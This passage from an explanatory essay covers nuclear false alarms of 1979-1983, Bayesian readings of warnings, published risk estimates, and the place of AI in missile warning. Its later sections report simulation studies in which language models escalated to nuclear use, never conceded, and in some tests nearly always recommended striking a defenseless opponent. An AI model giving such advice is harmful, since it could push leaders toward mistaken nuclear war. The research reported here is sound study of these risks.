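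In a crisis, a false alarm is also more likely to get past the checks and leaders are more likely to launch in response, which makes averages misleading. Suppose that in ordinary times one false alarm in 1,000 gets past the checks and leaders would then launch one time in 100, while in a crisis one in 10 gets past the checks and leaders would then launch half the time. Even if only one false alarm in 100 happens during a crisis, crises account for about 98 percent of the risk of a launch.

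### What an alarm is worth as evidence

Bayes's theorem combines new evidence with an earlier estimate of how likely something was, known as the prior. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and detects 99 percent of real attacks. Suppose also that in ordinary times the prior chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 on any day. Over ten million such days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean only about a 1 percent chance of a real attack.

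In a severe crisis, the prior probability of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 100. Over 100,000 such days, there would be 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 990 of them and raise only 99 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a 91 percent chance of attack, even with the same equipment.

If a second sensor that misses 5 percent of attacks detects nothing when an attack should be visible to it, only about 50 of the 990 real attacks still fit the evidence, along with nearly all of the 99 false alarms. The chance of a real attack falls from 91 percent to about 33 percent.

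| Prior chance of attack that day | After an alarm | After the second sensor detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 33% |

In the earlier example of a launch decision, a leader with secure forces had to be about 95 percent sure of an attack before launching, and a leader with vulnerable forces about 67 percent. After a single alarm in a severe crisis, the estimated probability of an attack would be 91 percent, so only the leader with vulnerable forces would launch. Waiting a few minutes for the second sensor could prevent a war, because he would not launch if it detected nothing.

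An empty radar screen is evidence against an attack only if the radar could already have detected a missile. Until then, the probability stays at 91 percent. Petrov was in this position in 1983, but an American officer would have had a shorter wait. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) estimates that a second kind of sensor could confirm a launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after it happened, which is sooner than the published warning times of the BMEWS radars imply.

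The prior has a large effect on the result, and officials have to estimate it even though nobody can measure it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that nothing was more serious than a possible rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use "from 5 to 15 per cent."

NORAD roughly took the prior into account. Barrett and colleagues (2013), in their *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning what analysts knew about Soviet intentions and preparations. Signs of an attack from any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence could supply one sign and a false alarm the other. Taken literally, the rule allowed high confidence even if the second kind of sensor had detected nothing. In that case, the probability in the example above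 would be only 33 percent.

Blair also reported that in a crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have disabled it. This was partly reasonable, because the absence of detections is reassuring only if the sensor is working. But it meant that a sensor failure during a crisis could have produced high confidence in an attack even if no one had detected a missile.

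### The same alarms in worse circumstances

The November 1979 alarm would have been harder to dismiss in a crisis. Wright thinks the officers were skeptical from the start partly because tensions were low, and he notes that tensions rose sharply within months, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The National Security Archive describes relations as already strained in 1979, so "low" may be too strong, but no confrontation had given officers reason to expect an attack.

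Checking the sensors would still have protected them from mistaking the false alarm for an attack. With the crisis prior of 1 in 100, the display alone would have raised the probability of attack to 91 percent. Finding that the satellites had detected nothing would have lowered it to 33 percent, and finding the same for the coastal radars would have lowered it to about 2 percent, if the two kinds of sensor miss attacks independently.

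Time would have been a bigger problem. The display showed submarine-launched missiles, which Marsh estimates would land 9 to 12 minutes after launch. She allows at least 3 minutes to carry out a launch order, so a president who wanted to launch before impact would have had to decide within 6 to 9 minutes. The officers took just under 6 minutes to agree that there was no attack. They had noticed serious inconsistencies within the first minute, but in a crisis they might have wanted more evidence before ruling one out.

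Precautions could also have made the situation worse. Sagan thought that officials might have been more nervous during a confrontation and sent bombers into the air. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an antinuclear group, describes the danger that the Soviet Union could have noticed and responded, and that its response could have seemed to confirm the original alarm. Under the rule Blair described, intelligence about Soviet preparations could have counted as a second sign of attack, even if the Soviet Union was only reacting to the American alert.

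Sagan worried that the false data in June 1980 might have coincided with a Soviet missile test, so that the satellites registered real launches while SAC's screen showed false ones. The example is realistic, because a Soviet training launch had caused a threat assessment conference less than three months earlier. But officers would have had good reasons to doubt that the real launches matched those on the screen. In March the satellites had registered only a handful of missiles, not hundreds or thousands, and officers had quickly established where they landed. Marsh notes that two kinds of sensor have to agree roughly on where the missiles came from and where they will land.

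Such a coincidence was also unlikely for any one alarm. If Soviet launches produced ten minutes of ambiguous data 100 times a year, a half-hour false alarm would overlap with one of these periods less than 1 percent of the time. An overlap would most likely have led to a longer and more confused conference, during which SAC's bombers might have taken off.

The small number of missiles shown in September 1983 was useful evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose that a real attack would begin with as few as five missiles one time in 50, while a false alarm would usually show only a few. The number would then cut the odds of a real attack by a factor of about 50. A 91 percent chance of a real attack (odds of 10 to 1) would fall to about 17 percent. If the computer had shown 100 launches, Petrov would have lost his main reason for doubt. He would still have distrusted the new system, but he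 would have had little to tell his superiors except that he did not believe the alarm.

A different officer in Petrov's place might have confirmed the alarm. Soviet leaders would then have received a wrong assessment from the specialists who knew the satellites best, and they might have issued the preliminary command that made a launch possible. They would probably not have launched, because the radars would have detected nothing in the last ten minutes and Soviet plans called for waiting until warheads exploded. Replacing Petrov would therefore have made the alarm considerably more dangerous only if the leaders above him had also abandoned their plans.

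Barrett and colleagues rank the 1983 alarm as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that did not escalate to a missile attack conference. They rank the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 higher because it was the only case they knew of in which warning data led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response.

### Whether June 1980 was a near miss

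Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war on June 3 and 6, 1980. An opinion article on Warrior Maven, a military affairs website, relies on their report to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated," and emphasizes that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

The senators were probably right about those two days in June 1980. No sensor had detected a launch, NORAD told SAC so almost immediately, and nobody had asked the president to decide anything. But their conclusion covers only those alarms. They list the November 1979 alarm without assessing how dangerous it was, and they do not consider what would have happened if the same alarms had come during a crisis.

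Sagan and Blair were more interested in what the same system might do under worse conditions. Sagan looked at the equipment and procedures, and Blair at the plans for launching on warning. Neither argument depends on war having been close in June 1980. The absence of a missile attack conference is good evidence that war was not close, but much weaker evidence against Sagan and Blair. It shows that officers dismissed the alarms early, so nobody learned how a president would have reacted to a more convincing one.

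*Launch Under Attack*, in War on the Rocks, supports Blair's concern about that last decision. It concludes that an option to launch earlier makes nuclear use more likely only when the warning is false, because the United States would retaliate for a real attack anyway. This argument is less persuasive if a real attack would have cut American leaders off from their submarines.

### Published estimates

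Several researchers have tried to quantify these risks. According to counts NORAD gave Marsh, conferences to evaluate possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. She attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile testing and new rules on when to hold a conference. Over the same period there were six threat assessment conferences, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. The 1980 figure is further evidence that the June 6 alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference.

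Marsh treated the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and estimated a rate of one a year. If the United States launched on the evidence of one kind of sensor, a false alarm serious enough to prompt a launch could reach the president about once a year. If two kinds of sensor had to agree, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes. For ICBMs, she calculated that the second would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so this would happen about once in 19,500 years.

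The contrast is a strong argument for waiting for a second sensor, but the second figure depends heavily on assuming that the sensors fail independently. Marsh's estimates are for peacetime. She also wrongly described all six events as cases in which the sensors had no sign of a launch. The sensors had detected real objects in two of them, the rocket body in October 1979 and the training launch in March 1980.

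In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) studied the risk of false alarms during a crisis. They argued that there would be almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack unless a country adopted launch on warning, and that both superpowers probably expected to adopt it in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they estimated about a 50 percent chance that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

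This estimate depends heavily on how long leaders have to decide. Barrett and colleagues use a formula in which the chance that an alarm lasts longer than *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time needed to resolve one. A 30-day crisis at the 1983 rate would include about 21 conferences. If they took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the chance that at least one would last more than 20 minutes, roughly the time available in an ICBM attack, is about 7 percent. For 3.25 minutes, a typical figure for a submarine attack, the chance is nearly 100 percent.

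The formula also treats an alarm that has lasted ten minutes as no easier to resolve than a new one. In reality, any missiles would come within radar range as time passes, so officers could check whether the attack was real. Marsh also objected to an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, which counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation became automatic if officers took too long to resolve one. An unresolved alarm would put leaders under great pressure, but they could still decide to wait.

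Barrett and colleagues tried to fill these gaps by estimating how often crises happen and how often leaders would launch. They thought one crisis every 50 years was the most likely rate and three the upper limit, and assumed that each crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. Because most of their inputs were uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values. The average risk of a mistaken launch was 2 percent a year and the median was 0.9 percent, with the middle 90 percent of results between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 1 percent.

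| Model | Situation | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Peacetime, one kind of sensor is enough | A serious false alarm about once a year | Counts some real detections as false |
| Marsh | Peacetime, two kinds of sensor must agree | Once in 19,500 years | Assumes independent errors |
| Wallace and colleagues | A lengthy crisis | About 50% per crisis | Depends on very short decision times |
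| Barrett and colleagues | Ordinary times and crises | 2% a year on average | Has almost no evidence on whether leaders would launch |

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability that a leader considering a launch would go ahead with it. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. For ordinary times, they had one case, in 1995, in which a leader considered a launch and did not launch, and this lowered the average to one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so that average remained one in two. Both figures come mostly from the starting assumption and are little evidence of how actual leaders would behave.

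The same method obscures the benefit of better equipment. If *n* threat assessment conferences have all ended without a missile attack conference, the method puts the chance for the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). In a simplified version, suppose the two countries together hold 1.7 threat assessment conferences a year for 37 years, or about 63. The expected rate of missile attack conferences is then 1.7/65, or 2.6 percent a year. With half as many threat assessment conferences, the rate is still 2.5 percent, because halving the conferences also halves the evidence that people can dismiss false alarms. The effect is weaker in the full model, but it still makes the model a poor guide to how much NORAD's repairs helped.

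The model is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. Keeping both countries' forces off high alert half the time would lower it to 0.5 percent. These results also depend on the model's assumptions, but they support the idea that leaders can reduce the danger by giving themselves more time, even if false alarms continue.

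Other estimates are similar. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds*, calculates that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years was greater than 50 percent, or a little over 1 percent a year at a constant rate. The engineer Martin Hellman estimated about a 1 percent chance each year that deterrence between the United States and Russia would fail. The similar numbers are not independent confirmation, because both estimates cover more than false alarms and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that such calculations also help find paths to nuclear war that people might otherwise overlook, which is a better reason for making them than the precision of the results.

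### Safety or luck

Decades without an accidental nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk was very small. Barrett and colleagues calculate that the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 rule out an average risk above about 8 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. The record is consistent with a risk of 2 percent a year, which would have given a 47 percent chance of no war over those years, and with a risk of 0.1 percent, which would have given a 96 percent chance.

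NORAD held 999 conferences on possible threats between 1977 and 1983, and none became a missile attack conference. If all of them had been equally difficult to resolve, this would put the escalation rate below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. At the rate of conferences in 1983, however, a 0.3 percent escalation rate would still mean a missile attack conference about every 16 months. Most of the 999 were also easy to resolve, so the six threat assessment conferences are more relevant. None of the six escalated further, but so few cases only rule out escalation rates above about 39 percent, and none of them happened during a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962.

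A false alarm that officers dismiss is evidence both that such alarms happen and that people can recognize them. People can disagree about whether the same alarm is good news partly because they expected different things beforehand. After the false alarms of June 1980, someone who had thought the equipment was almost perfect should have been more worried, while someone who already expected several computer errors a year had some reason to be reassured.

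Wright credits both safeguards and luck. One way to separate them is to ask whether the thing that exposed a false alarm would be there the next time. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers relied mainly on direct feeds from the sensors, which were a permanent part of the system. In June they were also lucky that the chip sent different numbers to different posts. Petrov had fewer safeguards. He depended on the low number of reported missiles, which could easily have been higher, and on his own willingness to distrust the computer. The Soviet plan to wait for explosions was also a safeguard, but it went untested that night.

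It is hard to know how well this record applies today. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2013 that NORAD had not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examined a redacted American missile-warning instruction. He reports that its doctrine for regional missile warning accepts possible false warnings to gain more time to alert forces.

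## What the alarms imply for AI advice on warning and nuclear decisions

A military that accepts more false warnings to gain time depends more on the people or systems that tell them apart from real ones. In 1979 and 1980, duty officers did this by comparing displays and telephoning each other. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take over parts of that work, from picking out a missile plume in an infrared image to advising a president. The alarms of 1979 to 1983 help show what might go wrong, because in each case people had to decide whether to believe a computer.

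The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the September 1983 alarm as "Nuclear False Alarm." Its reports include copies of Wikipedia's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident* (2003) and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019). The Wikipedia article overstates the danger by describing an immediate counterattack as compulsory under Soviet strategy. According to Podvig's evidence, Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions. Including the alarm in the database makes sense only if AI covers any software that classifies what a sensor has detected. Today the term usually means machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from many examples, and there is no evidence that the Soviet satellite system, Oko, worked that way. The 1983 alarm is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a computer's warning than about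 how a modern AI system would produce one.

### Where AI could enter

| Task | Main danger, judging by the alarms | Public evidence on AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | Technical: an unfamiliar scene looks like a missile | In use for identifying targets in conventional war |
| Combining sensor data | Technical: one fault corrupts several warnings | In use on conventional battlefields |
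| Summarizing for commanders | Organizational: officers lose sight of the evidence | Language models are entering defense work |
| Recommending responses | Organizational and structural: rigid instructions and pressure to act early | Mostly in development |
| Authorizing a launch | Structural: leaders fear they will have no time to decide | Most nuclear-armed states have ruled it out |

Public evidence about AI in missile warning is thin. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists nuclear command and control among the areas where militaries are adopting AI, but describes no particular system in that area. Its detailed examples come from conventional war. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. An Army corps using it needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.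 American commanders reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. Ukraine uses similar software to combine its battlefield sensor data. Most military systems of this kind are still in research and development.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply, are also entering defense work. By their count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Governments have been much less definite about the tasks that come before that decision, and all the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 arose in those tasks.

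An AI system that mistook sunlit clouds for missile plumes would repeat Oko's probable error, though better engineering might prevent that. An AI system that merged data from every sensor could become a shared point of failure, like NORAD's small communications computer in June 1980. AI summaries of warning data are more of an organizational matter, because someone has to decide which officers still get the underlying data.

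AI recommendations combine organizational and structural dangers. SAC's old instruction to alert the bombers on any sign of attack was in effect a recommendation written in advance. A system trained to follow such instructions would have given the same advice faster on June 3. Advice to launch before impact would mainly tempt a country whose forces or leaders might not survive an attack.

The same fear is the main reason a government might automate the launch itself, but there could also be a strategic one. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government could therefore see some advantage in giving up control, much as American planners saw an advantage in leaving Moscow uncertain about launch on warning.

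### What AI could improve

AI might distinguish missiles from other objects more accurately, detect launches earlier and leave people more time to decide. The case for more accurate identification is the strongest. A program trained on thousands of old radar tracks might have recognized the rocket body that caused the false alarm at the Mount Hebo radar in October 1979, especially if it could also check a catalog of objects about to fall out of orbit. The Soviet engineers who improved Oko had detailed records of how the Earth looked in infrared, which is the kind of data machine learning needs.

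Catching other errors would not have required AI. In June 1980 a simple program could have compared SAC's display with the direct satellite feed and reported that the satellites had detected nothing. The error checks NORAD added that year were conventional software, which engineers could test much more thoroughly than a system that learns its own rules.

A program could learn to detect a rising rocket from the many examples provided by missile tests, training flights and space launches. But it would have no real examples of a nuclear missile attack, which a warning system most needs to recognize, because no country has launched one. NORAD held 999 conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983, and none involved a real attack, so a program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every time, even though it could never warn of one.

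Developers would have to train the program on simulated attacks in place of real ones, and it would learn the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulations. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, the program would probably have classified the five that Oko reported in 1983 as a false alarm, as Petrov did. It might also have misclassified a real attack that opened with a few warheads meant to blind the radars.

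Simulated attack data got into NORAD's live displays in November 1979. Training and testing an AI adviser would require much more of this data, and more realistic simulations would be harder for officers to recognize as false. The obvious precaution is a separate test site like the one NORAD opened in 1980. But developers would also need to test the system on real data, because simulations can't include problems that nobody has anticipated. They could do this and still keep the test system separate by sending it a copy of the live sensor data over a one-way link, with no connection from its output to any command post.

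Conventional software and machine-learning systems can both misread unfamiliar scenes. In 1960, NORAD's computer assigned high confidence to a false warning caused by the moon. A machine-learning system can make the same kind of error with an image unlike any in its training data. The alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that probably caused the 1983 alarm was rare enough that a year of training images might not have included it.

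Consulting several AI systems would help less if they were trained on the same data. A gap in that data could cause errors in all of them at once, just as a shared processor can corrupt several warning channels. A different kind of sensor would be a better check than another program analyzing the same infrared image.

AI could probably do less to speed up detection, because it cannot make a radar detect missiles below the horizon. A program might pick out a missile's plume slightly sooner by responding to fainter signals, but it would also produce more false alarms.

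A faster assessment could give a president significantly more time to decide whether to launch. By Marsh's figures, a president who wanted to launch before a submarine attack hit would have 6 to 9 minutes to assess the warning and decide. The November 1979 assessment took just under 6 minutes, and one that long would leave him with anywhere from almost no time to about 3 minutes. If AI cut the assessment to 1 minute, he would have 5 to 8 minutes.

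He would have those minutes only if the war plans left them to him. With Maven, information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider such AI a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period, so the military seems to have used at least some of the saved time to strike faster. Nuclear planners could do the same by setting earlier deadlines or adding options for a quick launch, and an adversary who noticed might shorten its own deadlines. A rule of waiting for explosions before retaliating would give leaders more time than any improvement in software.

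### What a summary leaves out

In each of the main alarms, people recognized the error with something that a short summary could easily have left out.

| Alarm | What exposed the error | What someone relying on a summary would also need |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Direct sensor lines carried no sign of a launch | Sensor data that had not passed through the summarizing system |
| June 1980 | The direct feeds were empty and the command posts had different numbers | Each post's figures, with the contradictions left in |
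| September 1983 | Five missiles made no sense as an attack, and the system was new | Knowledge of the system's weaknesses and of how an attack would probably begin |

A program asked for one clear assessment in June 1980 might have hidden the contradictions between displays by reporting the highest number or using the display it rated most reliable. A better program would put the contradictions at the top of its summary. But its designers would have to know in advance which contradictions mattered, and NORAD's computers sometimes gave conflicting reports of real events too.

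Petrov's judgment depended on unusual expertise. According to Russia Matters, he was a software engineer and the deputy head of a department for combat algorithms. He spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software and took regular shifts at the control center to stay familiar with the system. He therefore had technical grounds for distrusting the computer. An ordinary duty officer would rarely know an AI system so well, particularly one from an outside contractor. Even the developers of a machine-learning system often cannot explain why it classified a particular image as it did.

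A commander with no other evidence could still reject a summary because an attack seemed unlikely, but he would lose that reason for doubt in a crisis, when he would need it most.

In June 1980, NORAD could not see its own outgoing messages. The officers who monitor the sensors could be in the same position if an AI system wrote the summary for the president. As another safeguard, they would need to see the same text as the president and be able to tell him immediately if it was wrong.

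### How people respond to a machine's advice

People make two opposite mistakes with automated advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss something because the machine did not report it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Both have contributed to deaths in military operations. In 2003 an error in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

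In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries would use such advice. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was correct.

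Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After adjustment for other differences, people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching when given AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than people who know nothing or a lot.

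Switching was sometimes right, because the advice was often correct. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI corrected an error in about half of the switches they made after AI advice. For those with the most background, the share was nearly 70 percent. Knowledge of AI therefore seems to have helped people tell when to follow the advice, though the study does not establish what caused the difference.

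In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9 percent. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for other differences.

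The cadets did better, but their training may not be the reason. They also knew more about AI, had been more accurate in practice (77 percent compared with 52 percent), and took the test three years later. The adjustment accounts for the first two differences only as well as the survey measured them.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The number of rounds they analyzed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

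A missile warning system would be harder to doubt than the adviser in these experiments, whose recommendations were wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers would get little practice in overruling an AI system that had been right about thousands of sensor readings, and its first serious error might come during a crisis.

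Neither experiment tested what happens when the machine reports nothing, which could matter as much as a false alarm. NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, and each gave officers practice in judging ambiguous data. A filter that eliminated nine out of ten conferences would reduce their workload, but it would leave only about 25 a year among all the crews. Officers would have less chance to notice that the filter had removed something important, and less experience when a difficult case got through.

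### Language models in simulated crises

Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war.

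In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. A missile warning also imposes a deadline, so a model that gives restrained advice in tests without one might not do so during an alarm. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the minutes available.

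The rules encouraged escalation. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, nuclear weapons were effective against conventional forces, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that stayed cautious was likely to lose. The high rate of nuclear use therefore suggests that these models would use nuclear weapons to win a game, but it does not predict what they would advise a real president.

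Payne also included accidents, which replaced a model's action with a more extreme one. Only the model that had the accident was told it was unintended. Full strategic war occurred three times, twice because an accident escalated a lesser step that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Some of the paper's footnotes describe full war as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text attributes it to the accident rule. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war.

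Jensen and colleagues got much lower rates with a different kind of test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences about the situation, and eight models answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

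The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose nuclear use most often, did so in only 1.9 percent of its answers. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, because each of his games gave the models many chances to use nuclear weapons, with an average of about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it.

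Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for an adviser than a high average. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 percent. Jensen and colleagues introduced some of this variation by shuffling the options each time and using a setting that allows random variation. A more predictable setting would make a model repeat its answers more often, but would not make them correct. A commander who asked only once would not know that the same question could produce different advice.

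Small changes in the question also affected the models' choices. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, nuclear choices became more common when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. A false warning of a mass attack would imply that survival was at stake, and a list of military options might include a nuclear strike. One AI system's summary could therefore influence another system's recommendation even if neither had malfunctioned.

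Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language of the prompt could change whether a model recommended a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a nuclear power in the final round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, where the nuclear power was certain to win even without launching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 12 of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Five other models, from five companies, recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

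Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, the model recommended a launch 93 percent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. Adding the instruction to reason in English had raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent. With the original English prompts, which lacked that instruction, the rate was 97 percent when the nuclear power was losing badly, so an apparently harmless instruction mattered almost as much as the state of the game.

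This test was deliberately extreme. The instructions stated that the models' leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the decision as a game because some models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. Still, five models almost always recommended a launch, so a commander who consulted all five would have received nearly unanimous advice to destroy a defenseless opponent for no strategic reason. This is a reason not to treat agreement among AI systems as independent confirmation.

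None of these simulations tested whether a model could recognize a false alarm. In Payne's games the attacks really happened, even when they were accidental, and in the other two tests the models were told what the situation was. The simulations are therefore evidence about the last step toward a mistaken war, when leaders who believe a warning decide what to do. They provide little evidence about how often AI would produce a false warning or help someone dismiss one.

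A more relevant test would give a model the evidence available on June 3, 1980, including the changing missile counts, the conflicting displays and the satellites that had detected nothing. Researchers would have to disguise the details, because the real alarm is probably in the models' training data. They would also have to include some cases in which the attack is real, or a model could score perfectly by dismissing every alarm.

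Simulations also leave out most of what happens in a command post. A real president would consult people with legal duties, professional experience and families, and would hear the model's advice alongside theirs. Few studies compare models with people. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but nobody can test how those experts would behave if they thought missiles were really on their way.

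### What human control covers

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the final decision but not the software that warns a leader of an attack. American law has a similar gap. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The Biden administration had made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it.

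A promise to keep only launch decisions under human control would not have changed the alarms of 1979 to 1983, because people had full control over the use of nuclear weapons in every case. People also decided to start the bomber engines in June 1980.

The UN General Assembly has adopted wider language in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, which is specifically about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Its first operative paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands "human control and oversight" of these systems until all nuclear weapons have been eliminated. This plausibly includes the computers that combine warnings and advise commanders, as well as those that transmit a launch order.

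The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not legally binding, and all the nuclear weapons states either abstained or voted against this one, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS. Several of those governments had already promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They may not have wanted outside rules for the rest of the command system, or they may have objected to other parts of the text, which begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use.

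The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation's warning about "a global governance regime" concerned a separate resolution on military AI in general. The United Nations reported that this resolution passed 167 to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against it. It mainly arranged informal exchanges among governments in Geneva, so it did not settle what human control of a warning system should involve either.

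The earlier Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, deals more directly with the people who use AI. It calls for militaries to train personnel to understand what their AI systems can and cannot do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results give some support to this approach, but training cannot replace evidence that an officer never receives. Someone who approves an AI system's assessment without access to the sensor data may satisfy a requirement for human oversight and still have no way to discover that the assessment is wrong.
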